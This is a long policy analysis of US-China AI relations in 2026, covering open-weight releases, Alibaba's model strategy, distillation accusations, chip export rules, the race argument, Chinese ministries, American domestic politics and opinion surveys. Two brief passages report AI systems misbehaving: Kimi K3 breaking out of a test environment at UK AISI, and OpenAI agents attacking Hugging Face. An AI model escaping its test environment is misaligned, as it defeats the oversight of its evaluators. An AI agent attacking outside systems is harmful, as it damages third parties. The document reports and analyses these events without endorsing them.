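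But almost everything they have agreed requires little of either government. Neither has accepted an inspection, delayed a model or changed a chip rule. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding. According to a Reuters report relayed by United Daily News, Bessent said the race for AI leadership would not affect the understanding, and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

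Each government also has other reasons to talk. Graylin's Chinese contacts most often asked for companies to be taken off American sanctions and export-control lists, so AI safety may partly be a way to open that discussion. The Los Angeles Times describes an American worry that China will present itself as the weaker party to win concessions, as some in Washington believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. Trump could present the channel as a success of his personal diplomacy with Xi without asking American companies to do anything.

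An agreement that requires little of governments can still have value. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear, and that talks could still help each side understand the risks. But promises that require little are weak evidence of concern, because a government would make them whether or not it was worried. A reporting duty that applied to a country's own leading companies, or a warning about an incident that embarrassed one of them, would be better evidence.

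Neither government's account of the talks mentions open weights. The subject would be difficult to avoid if officials seriously discussed Bessent's concern about dangerous capabilities reaching non-state groups, since a published model is one of the easiest ways for such a group to get those capabilities. China's commerce ministry has cited the same concern as a reason for its proposed export controls. But an agreement on open weights would restrict the models that win Chinese companies foreign users, and would require the United States to decide what its own companies may publish.

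## Strategic rivalry and commercial interests

Several Chinese companies give away models that cost a great deal to train. This has been good business for most of them, largely because they are short of chips, and it has suited their government too. But a company that can serve its own customers has less reason to give its models away, and in November 2026 Alibaba kept its best model closed. American companies' views on open weights also depend a good deal on what they sell. The strategic argument that a country leading in AI must not slow down underlies this commercial dispute, and people use it to defend quite different policies.

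### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

American export controls have made the best AI chips scarce in China. A company that keeps its model closed can serve only as many users as its own or rented chips allow. If it publishes the weights, cloud companies abroad can run the model on chips the developer could not buy. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* points out that few teams could run Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max themselves, so most of the benefit would come from hosting companies competing to offer it cheaply.

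The developer loses much of the revenue from these users but becomes better known, which helps it raise money and find paying customers for its own service. Publishing may also help it recruit. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that openness makes a company more attractive to them.

Cheap open models also put pressure on the prices American companies charge. In August 2026 the open model Kimi K3 scored 60 on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, at an average cost of $0.86 per task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 57 and cost more than twice as much, at $2.03. But closed models can be cheap too, since Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 is closed and also scored 57, at $0.40 per task.

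A company can publish a model's weights and still charge the largest users. Alibaba lets businesses use Qwen3.8-Max internally for free. But a company that sells the model as a service, or a work assistant built on it, needs a separate licence once its annual revenue passes $50 million, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

Homeland Security News Wire argues that open release benefited the Chinese state by encouraging innovation at home and letting Chinese models spread abroad without an export licence. Chinese developers also learn from one another's releases, so fewer of them need to use scarce computing power to repeat the same experiments. The Wire China agrees that open weights have suited both the industry and Beijing so far, but adds that limits may now be necessary.

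### What the adoption figures leave out

Many people use Chinese open models, but nobody has a complete count. Researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere published Hugging Face's download history in November 2025. In the year to August 2025, models from Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads and models from American developers for just under 16 per cent. Much of the rest went to models from individuals and community groups. Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* describes Alibaba's Qwen as the world's most downloaded family of open-weight models.

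Download counts are a poor measure of use. An automated test may download the same file hundreds of times, while a cloud company may download a model once and serve it to a million people. Small models that fit on a laptop also tend to be downloaded more than large ones like K3. Hugging Face's counts exclude downloads from ModelScope, Alibaba's download site, which many Chinese developers use.

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose, measures use more directly. In December 2025 OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published a study of the service's traffic, which found that Chinese open models had risen from about 1 per cent of weekly traffic in late 2024 to almost 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13 per cent over the year. According to later figures reported by Dawn, the combined share of Google, Anthropic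 and OpenAI fell from 55 per cent to 33 per cent between January and June 2026.

The three American companies may still have gained business over those months, since they handled more traffic in June than in January if OpenRouter's total grew by more than two-thirds. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch models to save money. Its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, businesses with their own contracts, and anyone who runs an open model on private hardware. They don't measure income either, and Mozilla's estimate that open models earn about 4 per cent of the revenue suggests that popularity has been hard to turn into money.

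### Why Alibaba closed its best model again

Alibaba has changed its policy on releasing its flagship models. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates the closed models to January 2025, when the company began its Max line and offered it only through its own services. AI Central dates the change to September 2025, when Qwen3-Max launched without weights. Either way, Alibaba reserved its most capable models for paying customers and published smaller ones.

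In August 2026 Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its first Max model with public weights. *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* (Lv, 2026) links the decision to DeepSeek's success in using open release to win a distinct part of the market. The public version handled only text, while Alibaba's own service also accepted images and video. On 16 November the company launched Qwen4-Max without downloadable weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but the launch looks more like a return to Alibaba's earlier practice of withholding Max weights.

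The most likely reasons are commercial. Alibaba owns a large cloud business and designs its own chips, so it depends less than Moonshot or Z.ai on other companies to reach users. Bloomberg reports that Alibaba's chief executive wants 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032. Alibaba has to earn back the cost of building it, and publishing the weights would let other cloud companies sell its best model without paying to train it. They could also study the model's design and use it as the starting point for their own models.

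Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens, compared with $2.00 for Qwen3.8-Max at launch, so Alibaba doesn't seem to have closed the model to charge more. The lower price suggests that the company wants customers on its own cloud, and it shows that a closed Chinese model can also put pressure on American prices.

China's October export proposals may have had some influence on Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max, which is above their two-trillion-parameter threshold. But Alibaba had withheld Max models long before the proposals existed, and DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly registered their releases without difficulty. When Alibaba kept an earlier flagship closed, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai continued to publish their models. Webster therefore concluded in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that Alibaba had followed its own strategy and not government instructions.

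Safety could also have played a part. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba strengthened Qwen4-Max's security after a series of incidents raised concern about open-weight models. Alibaba still plans to publish smaller versions. Moonshot and Z.ai would find the same strategy harder to follow because they lack a cloud business of Alibaba's size, but training costs and investors' demands for revenue push them toward it too.

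### American companies and the July letter

When models get cheaper, people run them more and need more chips, so Nvidia gains from a good free model whoever made it. Forlini (2026) adds in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large Nvidia customers, are trying to depend less on Nvidia, so businesses that run open models could become Nvidia's main market. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. Replit, which builds programming tools on other companies' models, wants cheaper models.

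Companies that sell access to closed models lose pricing power. This matters especially to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both planning to sell shares to the public in 2026.

On 24 July, as officials considered restricting Chinese models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" in his first post on X. Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories at the launch. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Meta, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, SpaceX and Amazon, which was not among the original signatories. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026).

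Much of the letter is about economics, and its signatories, including Nvidia, never mention China. They argue that open weights save businesses from paying "frontier-model prices for every task" and from depending on one supplier. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid premature restrictions on open models.

That omission helps explain how OpenAI could sign. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models at the time. OpenAI publishes an open model itself, so it could support American open weights and still want action against Chinese ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson publicly said Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" but a reason for a national framework.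 The company had not explained how that framework would work.

OpenAI and Anthropic apparently wanted to constrain American competitors as well. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two companies lobbied for Meta and SpaceXAI to face the same government reviews of their models. David Sacks, who advises the administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep competitors out.

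These accounts of private lobbying rely mostly on unnamed sources, and The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. Public records confirm the spending but not its purpose. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 lobbying the federal government on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The total doesn't show how much of that lobbying concerned open weights.

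The campaign against restrictions seems to have succeeded for a time. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* relays a report that the administration shelved sanctions and bans and turned to making American models more competitive. Xi's planned September visit may have mattered as much as the lobbying, because industry officials expected no harsh measures before it.

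### Anthropic's position and the distillation dispute

Anthropic answered the letter on 27 July with a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

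He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that openness helps defenders, arguing that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

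All three measures could also help Anthropic's business. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. Mandatory tests would apply to everyone, but open models might be less likely to pass if the testers tried removing their safeguards. A testing rule could amount to a ban on publishing a sufficiently dangerous model. Amodei had argued for chip controls long before K3 appeared, so the commercial benefit doesn't show that he is insincere. His stated position is also compatible with lobbying against particular Chinese companies. Anthropic declined to comment on the reports that it had done so.

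The distillation accusations began before K3. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three immediately answered reporters' questions. In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, and Moonshot does not seem to have replied publicly.

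DeepSeek had answered a similar accusation from OpenAI. In material published with a *Nature* paper in September 2025, its researchers wrote that the web pages in their training data contained some answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that they had not included these deliberately. The denial covers only the data for one base model, not everything the company did later.

Even if Anthropic's count is right, it doesn't show how much the Chinese models gained. If we assume, for illustration, that each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would come to 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. But a small set of good examples can have a large effect late in training, when a model learns to reason or use tools. Amodei claims that distillation brings Chinese models to within a few months of American ones without letting them overtake. An outsider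 would need the companies' training records to check this.

The letter's signatories defended distillation as a normal technique and asked for narrow legal remedies against unlawful uses of it. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that the administration defended open development in the same week, which let it criticise Moonshot without opposing open weights. But advocates of open models fear that a broad definition of theft could also restrict models developed independently.

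### Chip controls up to November 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and has since tightened and loosened the rules several times. In September 2025 it extended existing restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by a restricted company. Liu (2025) reported in *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure* that China's commerce ministry called the extension "extremely malicious". The following month China announced much wider controls on rare earths, and the two governments then suspended both measures under a trade truce. That December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

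The rule of 16 November 2026 closed a different route to the best chips, which Chinese companies could not freely buy but could rent in data centres abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign data centres would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. Smuggled chips would have supplied another 7 per cent.

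Under the rule described in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if the centre will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. Centres that already provide such access must obtain a licence within 90 days. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. The rule formally rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on closed model weights.

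The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and developers might sustain 40 per cent of that in training. A model that takes 10^25 operations, roughly the low estimate for K3, would therefore need:

10^25 ÷ (750 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or just over a year

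A Chinese company could still rent enough computing power to serve some customers or train a smaller model, but a frontier model that took a year to train would probably be out of date by the time it was finished.

The rule could reduce open release, because Chinese companies may train fewer strong models and those short of money may want to sell access to the ones they have. But it could also encourage open release. The rule probably does not apply to a foreign cloud company that runs published Chinese weights for its own customers, since that company is apparently not giving a Chinese company computing power. A Chinese developer that can't rent chips abroad would then have another reason to publish its weights and let others run them.

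Beijing objected strongly but did not retaliate immediately. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "a typical act of economic coercion", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported the same day that the commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Two days later Xi received Trump warmly in Shenzhen and said the two countries should keep their disagreements from escalating.

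China had stronger measures available, such as reviving its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, the suspension of which was due to expire at the end of November. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thinks Chinese officials blamed the new controls on divisions within the administration and saw Trump as their best hope of stopping more. The Commerce Department gave them some grounds for this by saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Investors expected Chinese companies to buy more domestic chips. Shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose as much as 9 per cent, while those in Z.ai fell 6.8 per cent.

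### The race argument, premise by premise

Chip controls rest on the belief that it matters who has the best AI. The race argument goes further and concludes that the leader should not slow down, even to reduce a risk of catastrophe. It needs four premises:

1. A lead in AI matters decisively.
2. Restraint would forfeit the lead.
3. The rival will not restrain itself.
4. Losing would be worse than the risk that racing adds.

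Amodei gives the clearest reason to think a lead in AI is decisive. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or impose extreme repression. A small lead might also grow if AI speeds up AI research. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, notes that Anthropic already writes 80 per cent of its code with its own tool.

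The main objection is that recent leads have been short and had limited effects. Mythos Preview led at writing exploits for only about four months before GLM-5.3 came close to it, and that lead didn't give the United States lasting superiority, even in cybersecurity. This example covers only one field, and a model that greatly accelerated research could have a different effect, but nobody has shown how many months' lead would be enough to secure lasting superiority.

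The measured lag also supports the premise that restraint puts a country at a disadvantage. If open Chinese models are four to eight months behind, an American halt of that length could let them catch up. But most proposed safety measures are much milder. A developer that gives the government 30 days to test a finished model can keep training the next one, so the testing delays a product but not research. If Chinese companies depend on distillation, as Anthropic claims, a delayed release would slow them too, because they couldn't copy a model they had no access to.

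There is some evidence that China won't hold back. Officials and state media rejected the calls for slower development in September, and Alibaba has made artificial general intelligence its primary goal. But China hasn't refused all restraint. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for safety work, and the commerce ministry has proposed banning exports of some tools for making malicious code. Amodei himself thinks China might cooperate to prevent AI-made biological weapons, since it would also be a victim. A Chinese strategist could likewise argue that the United States won't hold back, citing Trump's promise not to put on the brakes.

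How much the rival's conduct matters depends on what each side wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, so neither can rely on a promise without enforcement. In a stag hunt, each side would prefer to hold back if the other does too, and races only because it doubts the other will, so reliable monitoring could be enough for both to hold back. On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. They blamed competitive pressure, and evidently thought their own companies could not easily slow down alone.

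The last premise involves a comparison that can be written as an inequality. Suppose racing lowers the chance of losing by *a* and raises the chance of a catastrophe by *b*. If *L* is the harm from losing and *C* the harm from the catastrophe, racing is worth it only if:

*a* × *L* > *b* × *C*

If racing cut the chance of losing by 20 percentage points and added 2 points of catastrophic risk, it would be worthwhile as long as the catastrophe was less than ten times as bad as losing. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. Someone who expects defeat to bring permanent repression will set *L* very high. The main objection is that humanity could not recover from extinction, whereas a country can recover from finishing a few months behind. A catastrophe would also strike the winner. If both countries use this argument to justify racing, both add to the risk.

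Even if all four premises are true, the argument doesn't imply a particular policy on open weights. Someone who judges the race by the single best model has reason to keep American weights away from Chinese developers. The signatories of the July letter judge it by how widely people use American AI, which is a reason to publish the weights. Openness hardly affects the danger Amodei fears most, because the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

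## Domestic politics and public opinion

Several Chinese ministries share responsibility for AI, and each tends to view open weights from the standpoint of its own work. In the United States, Republicans disagree with one another about AI nearly as much as they disagree with Democrats. American voters turned against data centres in 2026 and gave Democrats both houses of Congress in November. However, general worry about AI is weak evidence that people expect a catastrophe.

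### Who wants what in Beijing

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) polices what people in China can read online, including chatbot output. Bit Wise's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* describes a 2024 draft standard for public AI services that lists 31 risks and focuses on censorship. Developers must filter their training data and monitor user inputs and model answers. The authorities also run their own tests before a service opens to the public.

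The planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission, wants businesses to use AI throughout the economy. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the ministry tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, while Xi attached no conditions. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the ministry said in early November it was speeding up safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers.

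China's commerce ministry controls technology exports, but it also wants Chinese companies to sell abroad. It consulted companies before proposing the export controls in Announcement 48. The science ministry co-signed the proposal, although its usual job is to promote research.

Some of the government's scientific advisers worry more about losing control. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, and Xue Lan, who heads the expert committee behind the 2021 ethical norms, joined Western researchers in a 2024 *Science* article warning that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI. These advisers can now cite a Chinese example, since Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at UK AISI.

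Advisers influence policy partly through documents such as Framework 2.0. Sheehan and Singer found that its acknowledgments list leading laboratories and universities as well as Alibaba and Huawei. The CAC guided the work, so censors, safety researchers and companies that publish model weights all took part. It's therefore not surprising that the framework stops well short of telling anyone to keep a model closed.

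### The standards body's draft on open models

By the summer of 2026, China's standards body, presumably TC260, had begun drafting rules for how developers release open models and how others reuse them. TC260 had already described its concerns in Framework 2.0, in a passage that Sheehan and Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), called the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. The risks include a flaw in a base model spreading to every product built on it, and criminals being able to train "malicious models" more easily.

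Each risk calls for a different rule. A company building a customer-service program on Qwen could check it for inherited flaws, and would probably want to. A criminal who removes Qwen's safeguards won't follow a reuse standard, so the only useful rule would apply to the developer before release. Sheehan and Singer found the framework's technical remedies for open-source risks unsatisfying. TC260 has also drafted a guide to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. According to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent*, the guide covers how people deploy and use such agents, so the duties again fall on users.

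The new rules may also lack force. Bit Wise notes that a recommended standard isn't legally binding but can become binding in practice, because chatbot developers have to submit documents to the CAC for approval. Developers that only post weights online don't need this approval. Officials could fill this gap by making compliance with the standard a condition of the commerce ministry's automatic export licence. No ministry has announced such a plan, which would require close cooperation between the commerce ministry and the CAC's standards experts.

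### Would Beijing close models to protect the Party?

Foreign commentators often predict that China will eventually stop open releases because dissidents could use the models against the Communist Party. The prediction has some basis. Two of the three controls in the 2024 draft standard are monitoring users' questions and monitoring the model's answers, and open release removes both.

Webster still thinks this is an unlikely reason for a crackdown. To reach many people in China, a dissident has to use platforms that check identities and watch what users post. Developers also train some political discipline into the weights, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Webster adds that if discontent were widespread enough to overwhelm the police, it would threaten the Party with or without AI.

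The point about platforms is the most convincing, because a dissident is more likely to lack a safe way to distribute a pamphlet than the ability to write one. The October export draft also supports Webster, because it would regulate transfers abroad, whereas a government worried about its own dissidents would start with downloads inside China.

His point about hardware is weaker. Alibaba publishes Qwen models that run on one good computer, and writing a leaflet doesn't require Kimi K3. Developers can also remove a model's political restrictions. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Party censors. Foreign propagandists, whom the security minister Chen Yixin put first among his six threats, don't face Chinese identity checks. But they can use American models, so closing Chinese ones would do little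 to stop them.

Several developments would count against Webster:

- officials restrict downloads within China
- the CAC requires political tests before a developer publishes weights, even if it offers no chatbot
- officials withdraw small models, which are of little use for serious cyberattacks but are the easiest for a dissident to run
- the authorities blame a protest on a privately run model and then tighten the rules

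There was no clear public sign of any of these by early December 2026.

Webster considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible reason for restrictions, and the evidence from November fits this explanation better. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models after the export proposal. A month earlier, the security company CrowdStrike had said hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

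In July, Webster had suggested in Transpacifica that government limits might show up in two ways. A company known for publishing its best model might release only a closed one, or open models might contain limits the government had required. Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max and the weaker hacking abilities resemble these signs, but neither is a clear case. Alibaba had commercial reasons to keep the model closed, and no one has shown that officials ordered the changes. The companies may have been anticipating a rule, or may not have wanted criminals to use their products.

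### The Republican split

President Trump and his adviser David Sacks want American companies to build AI quickly with few restrictions. Other Republicans care most about keeping technology from China, and a third group distrusts large technology companies. Many Republicans hold all three views to some degree and disagree when they have to choose among them.

In November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gave critics of his own party's administration evidence by publishing the Commerce Department's export licence records. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by May. Also in November, leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

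Data centres also divided Republicans. Trump urged states to keep building them and conceded that the centres could "use a little public relations help", as NPR (2026) reported in September. But Republican candidates who had to win local elections wanted to slow construction.

These divisions make Republican policy on open weights hard to predict. A supporter of fast development can welcome every American release. Someone worried about China may want to ban Chinese models and keep China from getting the best American weights. A critic of the technology companies might like open models because they weaken OpenAI and Google, or dislike them because no company is responsible for what a downloaded copy does.

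### The fight over state AI laws

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so states have written their own. Technology companies want federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws. Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to two large bills in 2025 and failed both times, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026). In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

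Trump then tried to do part of this by executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states", according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, also attacked the order. Sacks tried to limit the damage by promising to leave state laws on children's safety alone.

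The administration can still pressure states without winning in court. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version drops important safety and testing requirements.

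In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In exchange, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and hire outside auditors. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model might do so by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack, or acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight. This definition includes both misuse and loss of control, and its threshold is much lower than a national or global disaster.

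The two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Like South Korea's law, the bill would almost certainly not cover Kimi K3. On 19 November Trahan proposed that state laws stricter than the bill should remain in force, which would leave companies with much of the variation between state laws that they dislike.

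People who oppose preemption don't necessarily want states to handle catastrophic risk. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to deal with disasters that cross state lines. He also told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He objects that Congress might stop states from acting and then fail to respond when a new danger appears.

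### Congress after the summer's incidents

Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican who had proposed banning Chinese AI imports, was investigating OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. No legislation followed. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), published later that month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

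In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau, Frame and colleagues report that the caucus plans to assess the causes of serious AI incidents and advise the rest of Congress. Democrats also signalled that they would examine how companies disclose safety incidents. They may do this through existing committees, because some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel that would take over part of their committees' work.

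From January 2027 Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They will still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a Trump veto, they would need two-thirds of both chambers, or 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that this favours light regulation. Investigations are easier than passing bills because a committee can demand documents from OpenAI without the president's signature.

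### How AI figured in the midterms

The polls seem to disagree about how much AI mattered on 3 November. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, adds that the same voters put AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

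Both results can be right. Voters can call many issues major when asked about each in turn, but AI ranks low when voters who also worry about prices have to choose what mattered most.

The local votes were clearer, with opponents of data centres winning 40 of 41 ballot contests, although the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republican voters also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted Republican.

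Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 65 per cent opposed local data centres. Asked why, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life, 13 per cent a broad distrust of AI and its industry, and 10 per cent utility bills. Opponents were more likely to support Democrats even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology, but this doesn't prove that data centres changed their votes.

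Catastrophic risk came up in the campaign. Jon Ossoff, who won re-election to the Senate in Georgia, accused technology executives of building bunkers while warning of human extinction. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado, won House seats with help from Public First, a political group that favours stricter regulation. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of 48 for its rival, Leading the Future. Leading the Future's higher win rate means little because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

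### What surveys measure

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries but not China. Pew Research Center (2026) repeated that survey's main question in the United States in June 2026. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* has figures on trust in governments, and Ipsos (2026) surveyed 32 countries. The table's figures for China come from an October 2025 poll by the public relations firm Edelman.

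| Survey | Sample | What people were asked | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus American panels | Whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | More concerned: about half in the US, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece; 16% in South Korea |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 American adults | The same | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
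| Stanford HAI | International survey | Whether they trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly | US 31%, Indonesia 76%, Singapore 81%, average 54% |
| Edelman, October 2025 | About 1,000 people in each of five countries | Whether they trust AI | China 87%, Brazil 67%, Germany 39%, Britain 36%, US 32% |

Small changes in wording affect survey results. Pew found in 2025 that 44 per cent of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI "effectively". That is well above the 31 per cent who trusted their government to do it "responsibly", though differences in sampling may also have contributed to the gap. Indians were the most trusting in Pew's survey, at 89 per cent.

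Americans lean towards more regulation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 41 per cent expected federal rules not to go far enough, while 27 per cent expected them to go too far. It also cites a Pew survey of 25 countries, in which a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China.

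The Chinese figure is particularly hard to interpret. Online panels in China tend to overrepresent urban, educated and prosperous people, who are more likely to have benefited from AI. Foreign organisations must work through licensed Chinese firms and get official approval for social surveys, so the most sensitive questions may never be asked. Respondents may also give answers they think are politically safe. The political scientists Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) found that about 90 per cent of Chinese respondents supported the Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did when a list experiment hid each person's answer.

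Trust in AI is a less dangerous subject than support for the Party, so the distortion is probably smaller. The 55-point gap between China and the United States is also too large to dismiss easily. But the Chinese government promotes AI heavily, and a question about trusting officials to regulate it would be much closer to a political test.

None of these questions measures belief in catastrophe. An American who is "more concerned than excited" about AI in daily life may be thinking of her job, her children's homework or fake videos. In the Ipsos survey, 52 per cent of people under 35 were nervous about AI and 56 per cent were excited, so some were both. Even a direct question about extinction would be hard to interpret, because someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent could reasonably say he is very concerned.

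### Does opinion predict policy?

Public opinion seems to have influenced AI policy in Texas. Governor Greg Abbott said in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but as opposition grew in 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and officials shut down the automatic system that issued them. Abbott lost his election anyway, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. His reversal shows that opinion can change what a politician promises, especially when a project burdens his own voters, but the permits show that policy may take longer to change.

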